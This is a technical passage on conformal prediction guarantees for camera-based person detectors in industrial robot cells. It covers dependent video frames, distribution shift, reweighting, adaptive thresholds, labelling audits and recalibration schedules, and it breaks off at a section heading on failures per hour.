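A camera in a single cell produces one long recording with no natural groups. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why ordinary split conformal prediction often works well on such data even though consecutive observations are far from exchangeable. They assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same at all times, and that the dependence between distant parts of it fades. If the detector was trained on separate data and treats each frame by itself, then for any gap of τ frames,

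probability of missing the next frame ≤ α + τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ).

Here n is the number of calibration frames, all with a person in view, and β(τ) measures how far the frames before a gap of τ frames are from being independent of those after it, with 0 meaning independent. The method does not change, and applying it does not require knowing τ. The proof compares the original series with one that has τ consecutive frames removed and the two remaining parts swapped. If the two versions have almost the same distribution, the next frame's score is almost equally likely to take any rank. Removing τ scores shifts the ranks by at most τ places, which accounts for the second term.

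Suppose the dependence has practically vanished after one minute, or 1,800 frames, and the engineer calibrates on an hour of footage, or 108,000 frames. The second term is then 1.7 percentage points, so a 1% budget guarantees a miss rate of at most 2.7%. Recording at a higher frame rate would not help, because τ and n would grow together. The second term depends on how long the recording is relative to how long the dependence lasts. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1,000 minutes of footage, or about 17 hours. If the same worker stays in view for a whole shift, the dependence may last that long, and 100 shifts of footage would then reduce the term only to about one point.

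An earlier result by Oliveira and colleagues has √(τ/n) in place of τ/(n + 1), up to logarithmic factors. For the same hour of footage, that term is 13 percentage points. Barber and Pananjady also show that their bound can't be improved by much, because for some stationary series the loss is about a quarter of the two added terms. A tracker that uses the previous L frames adds roughly L/n to the bound. If engineers trained the detector on earlier footage from the same camera, the bound also grows, because the first calibration frames may resemble the training data too closely.

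*Leave a Window Out* (2026) distinguishes results like these, which concern a fixed batch of dependent data, from methods for online prediction. With a fixed batch, the bound is still an average over calibration sets. An hour of video is more likely than 108,000 independent images to be an unlucky set, such as one that shows only easily visible workers.

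## How far can the miss rate exceed the bound when conditions change?

The bounds for video clips and long recordings assume that conditions in the factory stay the same between calibration and use. In practice, factories start running at night, buy new workwear and put up racks. Such a change in conditions is called a distribution shift. The original guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift, but a small one can raise the miss rate only slightly above the budget.

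### A bound that grows with the shift

The standard measure of a shift is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. It is 0 if the conditions are identical, and 1 if some event always happens under one and never under the other.

Suppose that 90% of a camera's images with people show someone upright, 8% someone crouching and 2% someone half hidden. The work then changes and the shares become 85%, 10% and 5%, although each type of image looks the same as before. The probability of "crouching or half hidden" rises from 10% to 15%. No event's probability changes by more, so the distance is 0.05.

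If the calibration images are independent draws from the old conditions, and the new image is an independent draw from the new ones, a short argument limits the damage:

1. Fix any threshold. If the loss lies between 0 and B, its expected value under the new conditions exceeds its expected value under the old ones by at most B times the distance. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove this for bounded losses in general.
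2. CRC sets the threshold on images from the old conditions, so the expected loss of one more image from those conditions is at most α.
3. The expected loss of the new image is therefore at most α + B × distance.

With a 1% budget, B = 1 and a distance of 0.05, the limit is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, or 6%.

The miss rate can reach this limit. Suppose 5% of the images with people now show a worker in a new reflective cape, for whom the detector returns no box at any score. If these images replace ones in which the detector used to find everyone, the original 1% of misses remains and the capes raise the miss rate to 6%.

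The published bounds are more general, and for this simple case they are looser. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that, for calibration images Z₁, …, Zₙ and a new image Zₙ₊₁,

expected loss ≤ α + B × (TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)),

where TV is the distance between the distributions of two images. This adds up the distances instead of averaging them. For 999 images at a distance of 0.05 the sum is 49.95, which is no help when the loss can't exceed 1.

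Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, obtain an average. For ordinary conformal prediction, they prove that

probability of a miss ≤ α + (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / (n + 1).

Here Dᵢ compares the full list of n + 1 scores with the same list after the i-th calibration example and the new example are swapped. If the examples are independent and the distributions of those two are a distance d apart, Dᵢ is at most 2d − d². With d = 0.05 and n = 999, the limit on the miss rate is 10.7%. This limit is nearly twice as loose as the one from the short argument because a swap changes two positions in the list. But the theorem does not assume anything about how the examples are related, so it also covers calibration images from differing conditions and dependence between frames. Farinhas and colleagues extend it to the bounded losses of CRC.

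All of these bounds add a term that stays the same size however low the limit on the miss rate is. Barber and colleagues point out that the increase can be substantial when the permitted error rate is very low. By the short argument, a distance of 0.05 raises a 20% limit to 25%, a 1% limit to 6% and a 0.1% limit to 5.1%. To promise a miss rate of at most twice the limit, an engineer would need to know that the distance is no larger than the limit.

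### Pixels, scores and losses

Farinhas and colleagues note that the size of the added term is usually unknown. It also can't be estimated directly for camera images. Two sets of images from the same camera on the same day share almost no images, so a direct comparison would put the distance between them at 1.

Even if the distance between images were known exactly, it could overstate how much a change affects the detector. If one pixel of the sensor fails and stays black, the event "this pixel is black" goes from rare to certain. The distance rises to nearly 1, and the bound then allows the detector to miss everyone, even though one dead pixel among 307,200 would hardly change its scores.

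The theorem by Barber and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it uses the distance between scores, which is never larger than the distance between the images behind them. They describe a regression problem in which the distance between the inputs stays well above zero while the distance between the prediction errors falls almost to zero. In a robot cell, the relevant scores are the alarm scores of images with people.

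Comparing scores can still exaggerate how much the miss rate could rise. If the threshold is 0.31 and a dirty lens lowers every score of 0.9 to 0.7, all of those scores change, but the detector still misses none of those people. The miss rate rises only if images that used to score above the threshold now score below it, so the most informative distance is between losses at the threshold in use.

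Measuring that distance takes labelled images from the new conditions, and an engineer who has those can count the misses instead. The theorem explains why conformal methods often work reasonably well when exchangeability fails slightly, but an engineer can't use it to certify a detector's miss rate in a factory that has changed. Barber and colleagues call the result "meaningless" when the upper bound is extremely large. They leave open whether there is any way to tell from the data that the guarantee is likely to hold.

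We also don't know in advance whether a change will raise or lower the miss rate. Brighter lamps might lower it, for example. Barber and colleagues prove a matching limit on how far the error rate can fall.

Slow drift can add up to a large change. If each day's images lie within a distance of 0.001 of the previous day's, their distance from the first day's images is at most 0.05 after 50 days. For a threshold calibrated on the first day to keep the miss rate at or below 1%, the limit then rises to 6%. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in a day is far too small to detect from a few hundred labelled images.

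Barber and colleagues used two and a half years of Australian electricity data to measure the effect of drift. They predicted how much power passed between two states, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With the 3,444 readings in their original order, the standard conformal method's intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the readings, the figure was 89.9%. Testing on a random split would therefore not have revealed the drift, just as it does not reveal dependence between frames.

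A change of place reduced coverage more. The same researchers used 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict voting changes in 1,957 counties elsewhere, and their 90% intervals contained the true value only 74.3% of the time. A supplier who calibrates a detector in one region's factories and sells it to factories in another takes a similar risk.

### What changes in a factory

Old calibration data can limit the effect of a change only if they already contain examples of the new conditions.

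| What changes | Examples | Could the old calibration data contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of known conditions | A night shift starts; winter brings darker mornings | Yes, if the recordings include nights and winter |
| Appearance of people | New protective clothing; workers carrying large loads | Loads, if workers carried them during recording; clothing only if someone already wore it |
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens; a knocked camera; ageing lamps | Ordinary dirt and old lamps, if recording lasted long enough; an accidental new camera angle, almost never |
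| Scene | New racks; a relocated bench | No, unless the layout changed during recording |
| Detector | A software update | The images, yes; the new detector's scores, no |

When the mix of image types changes, the old average miss rate gives a much tighter limit than the total-variation bound. In the posture example, half-hidden workers went from 2% to 5% of the images. Before the change, the detector could have missed at most half of them, because missing half of 2% uses up the 1% budget. After the change, missing half of them would give a miss rate of 2.5%. Neither of the other two types grew by a larger factor, so the overall miss rate can be at most 2.5%, compared with 6% under the total-variation bound.

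The limit on the miss rate is generally the budget multiplied by the largest factor by which any condition's share of the images has grown. If 20% of the calibration images come from the night shift and the factory then works only at night, the factor is 5, so a 1% budget gives a limit of 5%. Adding the total-variation distance to the budget instead could give a limit as high as 81%, because the distance could be as large as 0.8. But the multiplication rule requires that night images still look as they did during calibration. It also gives no useful limit for a condition absent from the calibration data, because the growth factor is then infinite.

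New clothing often looks unlike anything in the calibration images. A high-visibility vest might raise the detector's score for a worker and a hooded grey coverall might lower it, but the calibration images can't be used to bound either change. The same can be true of a large load that hides most of the person carrying it.

New racks don't change people's appearance, but they can hide the legs of upright workers who used to be fully visible in the aisle. Removing an object can also do harm, as with the coat on the hook.

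Managers know when new clothing, racks or software arrive. Unplanned changes, such as a lens getting dirty or a camera bracket slipping by a few degrees, can begin without anyone asking whether the threshold is still valid.

Unlike the other changes, a software update leaves the old images useful. The engineer can run the new detector on them and set a new threshold, provided that nobody used them to train it. An update can matter even if it leaves the model unchanged. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reran the YOLOv8 experiments of Andéol and colleagues and found a fault in the code around the detector. When the code processed one image at a time, the boxes had an average precision (a standard accuracy score out of 100) of 45.1. When it processed eight at a time, it padded the images to a common size but did not correct the boxes for the padding. The boxes landed far from the objects,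 and the average precision fell to 10.7 with the same model and photographs.

A calibration that only counts boxes would not have revealed this fault. In a smaller test with 300 calibration images, meeting the budget took 11.1 boxes per image with single images and 11.5 with batches. The fault probably also explains why Andéol and colleagues had to stretch YOLOv8's boxes by a factor of 3.9. With single images, the same settings needed a factor of 1.3, about the same as DETR. The researchers tested the explanation on one configuration, where batches raised the factor from 1.2 to 4.7.

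### Fog and night on the road

The same preprint, which reports an early stage of a project, tested how a calibrated threshold performs when visibility changes. The researchers used images of roads rather than factories, and ran YOLOv8x, the largest model in its family, without further training. For each image, they computed the fraction of road objects that had no matching box, and they allowed this fraction to average up to 20%.

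Their first collection, DAWN, contains real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow, 889 of them with clean labels. They calibrated one threshold for all four kinds of weather and repeated the test over 200 random splits. In fog, the detector missed 25.1% of objects on average, and the miss rate exceeded 20% in 98% of the splits.

The data used to set the threshold already included fog, which appears in 256 of the 889 images. The guarantee covers only the average over all weather, so this shortfall is expected. If that average was close to 20%, the detector missed about 18% in the other three conditions. In a week of constant fog, the miss rate would rise to the 25% found for fog. The multiplication rule gives an upper limit of 69% for such a week, far above the actual rate.

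With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the miss rate was between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind, but the detector raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

The second collection, BDD100K, included conditions that were missing from the calibration data. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, depending on the weather, which is 8 to 16 percentage points above the bound. Applied in reverse, step 1 of the short argument implies that the distance between daytime and night-time losses was at least about 0.08 to 0.16.

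Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the miss rate back within the budget, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so a robot arm that stops for any box would never move.

The effect of darkness on a robot cell with a 1% miss budget is hard to predict from these results. The cell's miss rate would be 1.4% to 1.8% if darkness multiplies it by 1.4 to 1.8, as on the road, but 9% to 17% if darkness adds 8 to 16 points. The experiment could not have settled which is right, because YOLOv8x failed to find between 11% and 18% of the objects even at the lowest score the researchers kept, so no threshold could have met a 1% budget.

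Factories also keep their lights on at night, and their cameras are usually closer to the people they watch. The published miss rates combine vehicles, bicycles and people, with no separate figure for people. The results still show that an ordinary change in driving conditions can raise the miss rate above 30% when the bound is 20%.

The extra misses may also go unnoticed. The preprint cites an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of road images, tuned its thresholds there and tested it on another. It missed 58.1% of the objects, but only 13.2% of the boxes it kept were false alarms. If dirt on a factory lens lowers all scores alike, false alarms will become rarer as misses become more common. The robot will then stop less often, and its operators may think the system has improved.

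### Equal shifts with unequal damage

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested whether the size of a shift can serve as a warning that a conformal guarantee will fail. The data were supply-chain records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which are tables, not images. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020 and tested them on later ones.

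There were eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or the sales office that would handle it. For each order, the conformal method returned a set of possible answers that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. All eight tasks came from the same business over the same months, but the results differed enormously:

| Task | Right answer included before the shift | Right answer included after the shift |
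|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Across the eight tasks, the loss ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Each calibration set contained at least 35,737 records, so small calibration sets did not cause the loss. Adding calibration data from the old conditions makes a threshold more precise only for those conditions.

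Lee also applied three standard shift detectors, which compare old and new data without using the model's errors. One of them trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. The detectors reported a shift for all eight tasks, whether the loss was 0.1 points or 77, so a reported shift is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The detectors' outputs had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the actual losses, though eight tasks are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

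The damage depended on which inputs each model had learned to use. Two of the worst-affected models relied on the sales document number, and only about 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and test records. The sales-office model could use the sales organisation, which had a 61% overlap. Similarly, a person detector that had learned to look for orange vests could miss more people if the company switched to grey ones, while a detector that had learned body shapes might be unaffected. A monitor that compares only the images would detect the same colour change in both cases.

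A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, like the one Thumm and colleagues added to their robot workspace, can still give the operator a reason to stop and collect labelled images. But the lack of an alarm is weaker evidence than it seems, and an alarm does not measure the new miss rate. The models' own outputs may give no warning either. In the tasks that failed worst, the sets of possible answers became smaller after the shift, so the models looked more certain even though they were mostly wrong.

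Lee proposes measuring how much of a model's prediction depends on its most important input, a check that requires no new data. Over 16 tasks from nine fields, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss. The check worked for models built from boosted decision trees. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant, so there is little reason to trust the check for a camera-based detector.

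Retraining adds further uncertainty. Lee trained every model 50 times, changing only the random seed. For payment terms, the reported confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation across the 50 versions was about half a percentage point before the shift and about 27 points after it. If person detectors behave similarly, a retrained detector that matches the old one on every calibration image could still respond quite differently to the next change in the factory.

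## Can the guarantee be repaired for changing conditions?

After a change in the factory, an engineer can always label new images and recalibrate. Researchers have looked for quicker repairs, which correct the old calibration, leave a margin for the change, or adjust the threshold while the machine runs. Nearly all of these repairs need information about the new conditions, but a detector in service provides little of it because the controller receives no record of the people the detector misses.

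### Reweighting the old images

Suppose 20% of the calibration images with people come from the night shift, and the factory then expands that shift until its share is 50%. The calibration images still show both shifts, but in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the proportions with weights. An image's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such an image under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. A night image has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a day image has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

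Angelopoulos and colleagues give the matching rule for conformal risk control. It chooses the highest threshold t for which

(w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + wB) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α,

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration image i and w is the weight of the new image. With 200 night images, 800 day images and a 1% budget, the weighted losses for a new night image may total at most 0.01 × 1,002.5 − 2.5 = 7.525. Three missed night images use that up, and so do twelve missed day images. Without weights, the limit would be nine missed images from either shift.

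The expected loss under the new conditions is then at most α if three things are true. First, the relation between image and label must be the same as before. This is a mild requirement here, because whether a picture shows a person hardly depends on when the camera took it. Second, every kind of image in the new conditions must have been possible in the old ones, which is not the case for images of a new hooded coverall. Third, the engineer must know the ratio.

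Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the ratio without labels by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and using its odds as weights. The training data can also include images without people. If the relation between image and label has not changed, the ratio for images with people differs from the ratio for all images only by a constant factor, which cancels out of the rule.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. After an artificial shift in the data, unweighted intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 82.2% of the time. The figure was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

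A camera image has 307,200 pixels instead of five variables, and Tibshirani and colleagues say the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate. A classifier for images would probably learn to recognise a new lamp or a moved bench, which may not affect how visible people are. If it becomes certain whether each image is old or new, as Lee's classifier nearly was on the supply-chain records, the old images get weights close to zero and the calibration set is useless. Even with five variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave infinite weights until the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

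Later work has not removed this difficulty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, classify the trajectories of moving systems. They approximate the ratio by comparing a trajectory's distances to its nearest neighbours in the old and new data, then clip the result to a fixed range. They acknowledge that the weights are not exact, so the exact guarantee does not hold with these weights.

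Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, instead allow for the error by setting a lower and an upper limit on each weight and using the least favourable combination. Their method predicts real numbers, but the same idea works in the rule for misses. Suppose every estimated weight is 1 but could be off by a factor of two either way. In the least favourable case, the new image and each calibration image with a miss count as 2, and each calibration image in which the detector found everyone counts as 0.5. With 999 calibration images and a 1% budget, the number of calibration misses allowed falls from nine to one.

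The weights are easiest to find when the engineer knows what changed. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a simple variable changed, and images with the same value of that variable look as they did before, the weights depend only on the ratio for that variable. The shift rota then gives the weights of 2.5 and 0.625.

Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is 640 for the 1,000 images from the two shifts. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everything else, so the group would grow from about 0.05% of the images to about 1%. By the rule of thumb, only a sixth of the sample is lost, and the paper shows that dividing the sample by 21 is too pessimistic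 in general. But the paper's own measure depends partly on the average ratio in the part of the new population with the highest ratios, a part whose size equals the error budget. With a budget of 1%, that part is almost exactly the small group. If the group consists of workers carrying a new kind of load, a calibration set of 999 images would include an average of only 0.5 images of them.

### Favouring recent images

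Farinhas and colleagues avoid the likelihood ratio. The engineer assigns each calibration image a weight between 0 and 1 in advance, usually giving more recent images higher weights. The new image has a weight of 1, and the rule is otherwise the same. The expected loss is at most α plus a weighted average of the distances between the old conditions and the new ones, so the bound still contains the unknown term described earlier.

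They tested it on 2,000 artificial data points, each with up to ten labels to find. The relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly after points 500 and 1,500, and the limit on missed labels was 20%. Ordinary conformal risk control missed 24.6% of labels on average. Using weights that shrank by 1% for each step into the past lowered this to 19.6%. When the relation drifted gradually instead, the average miss rates were 22.5% without the weights and 18.2% with them.

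Those weights would not work with a 1% budget. The series 0.99 + 0.99² + … never adds up to more than 99, so the left-hand side of the rule would stay above 1/100 even if the detector missed nobody. Weights that shrink by 0.1% per image can total almost 999, which is enough, but images from the old conditions then lose influence slowly. After 200 labelled images from the new conditions, the old images still carry about 82% of the calibration weight, compared with 13% when weights shrink by 1% per image.

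The method also had the correct labels for all earlier points at every step of the experiment. If a factory stops labelling after installation, its most recent calibration images date from the installation, so favouring them does not help.

### A threshold for each condition

Separate calibration sets for day and night, or for clear air and fog, give a separate guarantee in each condition. In the road experiments described earlier, this brought the miss rate in fog back within the budget but led to dozens of false alarms per image at night. Each guarantee still requires the images within its condition to be exchangeable.

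To choose a threshold, the machine must identify the current condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that estimators using only the camera failed to isolate fog. In a factory, a clock can indicate the work shift and a light sensor can measure brightness, but neither can detect a smear on the lens. The same paper describes a more flexible method that Vincent Blot and colleagues published in 2025. It replaces the single threshold with a function of the image and controls the average loss in every group the engineer defines, including overlapping groups. It also requires exchangeable data and a group label for each image. According to the paper, there is no known application of the method to a camera detector's threshold.

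The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so three conditions, such as night, dirty lens and winter clothing, give eight groups. For a 1% budget, each group needs at least 99 images with people, or 792 in all. For video, each group needs 99 clips or episodes.

An engineer can do without a condition label by always using the lowest of the eight thresholds. Lowering the threshold never raises the loss, so the bound holds in each condition and therefore in any mixture of them. The drawback is that the worst condition's threshold, with the false alarms it produces, applies on every shift.

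*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes another rule that needs no weather label. A model estimates the probability that each box is a real object, and the detector keeps a box if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. With λ = 99, it keeps every box with at least a 1% chance of being real. The rule does not yet have a guarantee on misses, but the researchers plan to add one.

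### A margin for the worst case

Maxime Cauchois and colleagues make the guarantee hold for every distribution within a given distance of the one the calibration data came from. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, summarise the method as calibrating to a stricter budget, set according to the distance, so that the error rate stays within the original budget for all of those distributions. The machine needs no extra information while it runs.

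The choice of distance matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the shares of upright, crouching and half-hidden workers went from 90%, 8% and 2% to 85%, 10% and 5%. The total-variation distance is 0.05. Protection against every shift of that size would require a budget of 1% − 5%, which is negative, so the machine could never move. The chi-squared divergence instead averages (w − 1)² over the old images, where w is the likelihood ratio. For the same change it is 0.053, and the highest error rate p that a shift of this size cannot push above 1% satisfies

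p + √(0.053 × p(1 − p)) = 0.01.

The solution is about 0.14%, which requires at least 713 calibration images with people and a much lower threshold.

In practice nobody knows the distance, and Gibbs and Candès note that this approach has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift. An engineer could calculate 0.053 only by knowing the new shares of the three postures, and weights could then repair the guarantee with a smaller loss. For a change that has not happened yet, such as next year's workwear, the distance has to be guessed, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the guess is.

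### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès take a different approach, which makes no assumption about how conditions change. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed budget α with a working budget αₜ and corrects it after every example:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the method made an error at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which they set to 0.005. For a detector, each step is a labelled frame with a person in view. With a 1% target miss rate, a miss lowers the working budget by 0.495 percentage points and a detection raises it by 0.005 points, so 99 detections cancel one miss. If the working budget falls below zero, the machine stops on every image until the budget recovers.

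The working budget can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the corrections therefore gives a limit on the average error over T steps:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting value of 1%, a step size of 0.005 and 10,000 labelled frames, the right-hand side is 0.995/50, or about 2 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the average miss rate is between 0% and 3%.

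The same sum gives a tighter limit on excess misses at the start. The working budget begins at 1% and cannot fall below −0.5%, so the first 10,000 labelled frames can contain at most 103 misses. A later stretch of the same length can contain about 300 if a long easy period has raised the working budget to nearly 100% beforehand.

Suppose workers walk upright in good light for 10,000 frames and the detector finds all of them. The working budget rises by 0.005 percentage points with each frame and reaches 51%, which puts the threshold near the middle of the calibration scores. A worker in a dark jacket then crouches by the bench. The method can miss this worker in 104 consecutive frames, about three and a half seconds, before the working budget falls below zero. The average error over the whole period is 1.03%, very close to the target, but all of the misses are of one person during one visit.

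Capping the working budget at 1% prevents this. Three misses in a row then always bring the budget below zero, and no stretch of 10,000 labelled frames can contain more than 103 misses. The average miss rate may fall below the target, which doesn't harm safety but causes additional stops.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed budget failed badly for some shares, such as those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to the target for all 12 shares they examined. They chose the four shares shown in the main text because the fixed budget had clearly failed on them.

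Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extend the update to other losses, such as the fraction of people missed. If θ is a setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises, their rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(lₜ − r),

where lₜ is the latest loss and r is the target. For a detector, θ could be 1 minus the threshold. The average loss differs from r by at most a constant divided by T, even if an adversary chooses the data. The rule needs a setting at which the loss is always below the target, and a robot cell can provide one by stopping.

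*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream of data. It does not guarantee anything about the next frame. Feldman and colleagues mention that their framework can also control losses defined over a period of time, which would let a user penalise runs of errors directly.

### Where the labels would come from

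In the share-price test, the right answer was available every day, but a robot cell provides no such feedback. If the controller treats the lack of feedback as success, it counts every person it detects and never records a miss. The working budget then climbs from 1% to 51% within 10,000 detections, which takes less than six minutes at 30 frames a second. The update is meant to protect the worker, but it would raise the threshold until the system missed people it should have detected.

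A second sensor could supply the missing answers, as in Feldman and colleagues' main example. A model estimates the distance to everything in a road scene from a colour image, and a depth sensor, which is often slower, later provides the true distances. With a target of 80%, the prediction intervals contained the true distance for 80.0% of pixels in the test period. However, they were 18 metres long on average, which would be too long to be useful in a cell a few metres across.

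If the second sensor finds everyone quickly enough to stop the robot, the robot should stop on that sensor's signal. The sensor is more useful as a source of labels when it is slow or imprecise, like a gate that counts people in and out but can't tell where they are standing. Its misses matter most when they coincide with the camera's. Suppose the camera misses two of 100 people, and the second sensor registers the remaining 98 but only one of those two, because a pallet hides the other person from both. The measured miss rate is 1/99, or about 1%, when the true rate is 2%. An adaptive method would leave the threshold unchanged. The second sensor's false alarms do less harm, since they look like misses by the camera and push the threshold down.

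People can also label a random sample of recorded images, including images without an alarm, because those contain the misses. If 4% of images contain people, as in the earlier example, an auditor has to check about 250,000 random images to find the 10,000 frames with people used in the calculation above. At 1,000 images a day, this takes 250 days. The gate also helps here, because it shows which recordings to search. The labels still arrive hours or days late, so an audit can correct the threshold for the following week but can't protect anyone at the bench before then.

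Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample from the new conditions in two ways:

1. They train an "audit model" on part of the sample to predict whether the original classifier's answer is right.
2. They adjust the classifier's probabilities with these predictions and calibrate the result on the rest of the sample.

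The guarantee comes entirely from the second step, so it holds even if the audit model is poor. A good audit model spreads the errors more evenly between easy and hard inputs. In another version, calibration makes the guarantee hold separately for inputs on which the audit model rates the classifier as reliable and for those on which it does not.

The method handles classification, so an engineer would use it in a robot cell to decide whether an image contains a person. For the reasons given earlier, the engineer would have to calibrate it only on images with people. A 1% budget requires at least 99 of these, not counting any used for the audit model. With that many new labels, the engineer could instead recalibrate the old detector. The audit model provides better scores but does not remove the need for labelling.

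### Tests that detect a change

Labelling is easier to justify if there is a signal that the old threshold has stopped working. Tests called conformal martingales check exchangeability continuously by placing imaginary bets on the rank of each new score among the scores so far. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy can expect to profit. The tester rejects exchangeability if the capital grows twentyfold. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20, however long the test runs.

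Such a test can run on alarm scores without labels, but it then detects every kind of change, including harmless ones. Consecutive video frames would also trigger it almost at once, because their ranks are easy to predict. The test therefore needs widely separated images, such as one random frame from each episode.

With labels, an engineer can bet on misses instead. Suppose someone labels one random frame from each of a series of randomly chosen episodes. The capital starts at 1, and each miss multiplies it by 5, while each find multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. If the true miss rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, it loses money on average. If the miss rate has risen to 5%, the capital grows by about 4% per frame and typically reaches 20 after about 73 frames.

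The table shows the typical delay when the bet suits the new miss rate. The last column assumes that 4% of images contain people and that an auditor has to search for them at random.

| Miss rate after the change | Labelled frames with people | Images to search |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 770 | 19,000 |
| 3% | 230 | 5,700 |
| 5% | 73 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 21 | 520 |

A test on labelled images detects a serious failure quickly, but detecting a doubling of the miss rate takes almost as many images as a full recalibration. The test may also give a false alarm when conditions haven't changed, because a threshold set to keep the miss rate at 1% on average can start out with a true miss rate slightly above 1%. Setting the threshold so that the miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence mostly avoids this.

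Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed sequential tests of this kind in 2021. Their tests respond to a harmful rise in a model's loss but do not respond to harmless shifts, a distinction that Lee's shift detectors could not make. WATCH, which Drew Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines martingales with the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when reweighting no longer explains the data. It still needs labels to detect a change in the relation between image and label.

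### Recalibration as routine work

Every dependable repair requires new labels, so a factory may as well plan to collect them. Suppose auditors label one frame from each of 20 episodes a day and the engineer always calibrates on the latest 999 frames. The oldest frames are then 50 days old, and the average age is 25 days. If conditions drift by a total-variation distance of 0.001 a day, as in the earlier example, and the episodes are independent, the bound of Farinhas and colleagues with equal weights allows a miss rate of up to 1% + 2 × 2.5% = 6%. With 200 episodes a day, the average age falls to 2.5 days and the limit to 1.5%. The useful interval between recalibrations therefore depends on both how fast auditors can label frames and how fast conditions in the factory change.

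Some events should trigger recalibration without waiting for the schedule:

- The factory updates the detector or the software around it, replaces or moves the camera, or changes the lighting. An update needs no new images, as explained earlier.
- New workwear, loads or racks arrive. Managers can stage and record episodes beforehand, though staged episodes may differ from real ones.
- The audit test raises an alarm, or the second sensor begins to disagree with the camera more often.
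- The robot stops less often although the gate counts as many visitors as before, as could happen with a dirty lens.

After such an event, no guarantee holds until auditors have labeled enough new frames. If 200 people enter the cell each day and auditors label one frame per visit, the minimum of 99 frames takes half a day, the 299 needed for 95% confidence take a day and a half, and 999 take five days. Until then, the cell needs protection that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a temporary fence or an arm speed too low to injure anyone.

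An engineer who recalibrates often may also be tempted to collect another set of images whenever a new threshold causes too many stops, hoping the next one will cause fewer. Suppose conditions are stable and the engineer calibrates ten times, each on 999 fresh images, then keeps the highest threshold. Each calibration has an average miss rate of 1%, but the highest of the ten thresholds has an average miss rate of about 1.5%. The engineer should commit, before collecting the images, to using the new threshold however often it stops the robot.

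## Can a bound per image be turned into failures per hour?

Even with regular recalibration, the threshold limits only the share of images or people that the detector misses, whereas machinery safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how often the machine has to stop for someone, and how often the detector misses that person in so many consecutive images that the machine cannot stop in time. The miss rate per image determines neither, so at the same rate of 1%, a robot cell could run for centuries without a dangerous failure or have one every time somebody walks in.

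### How the standards count failures

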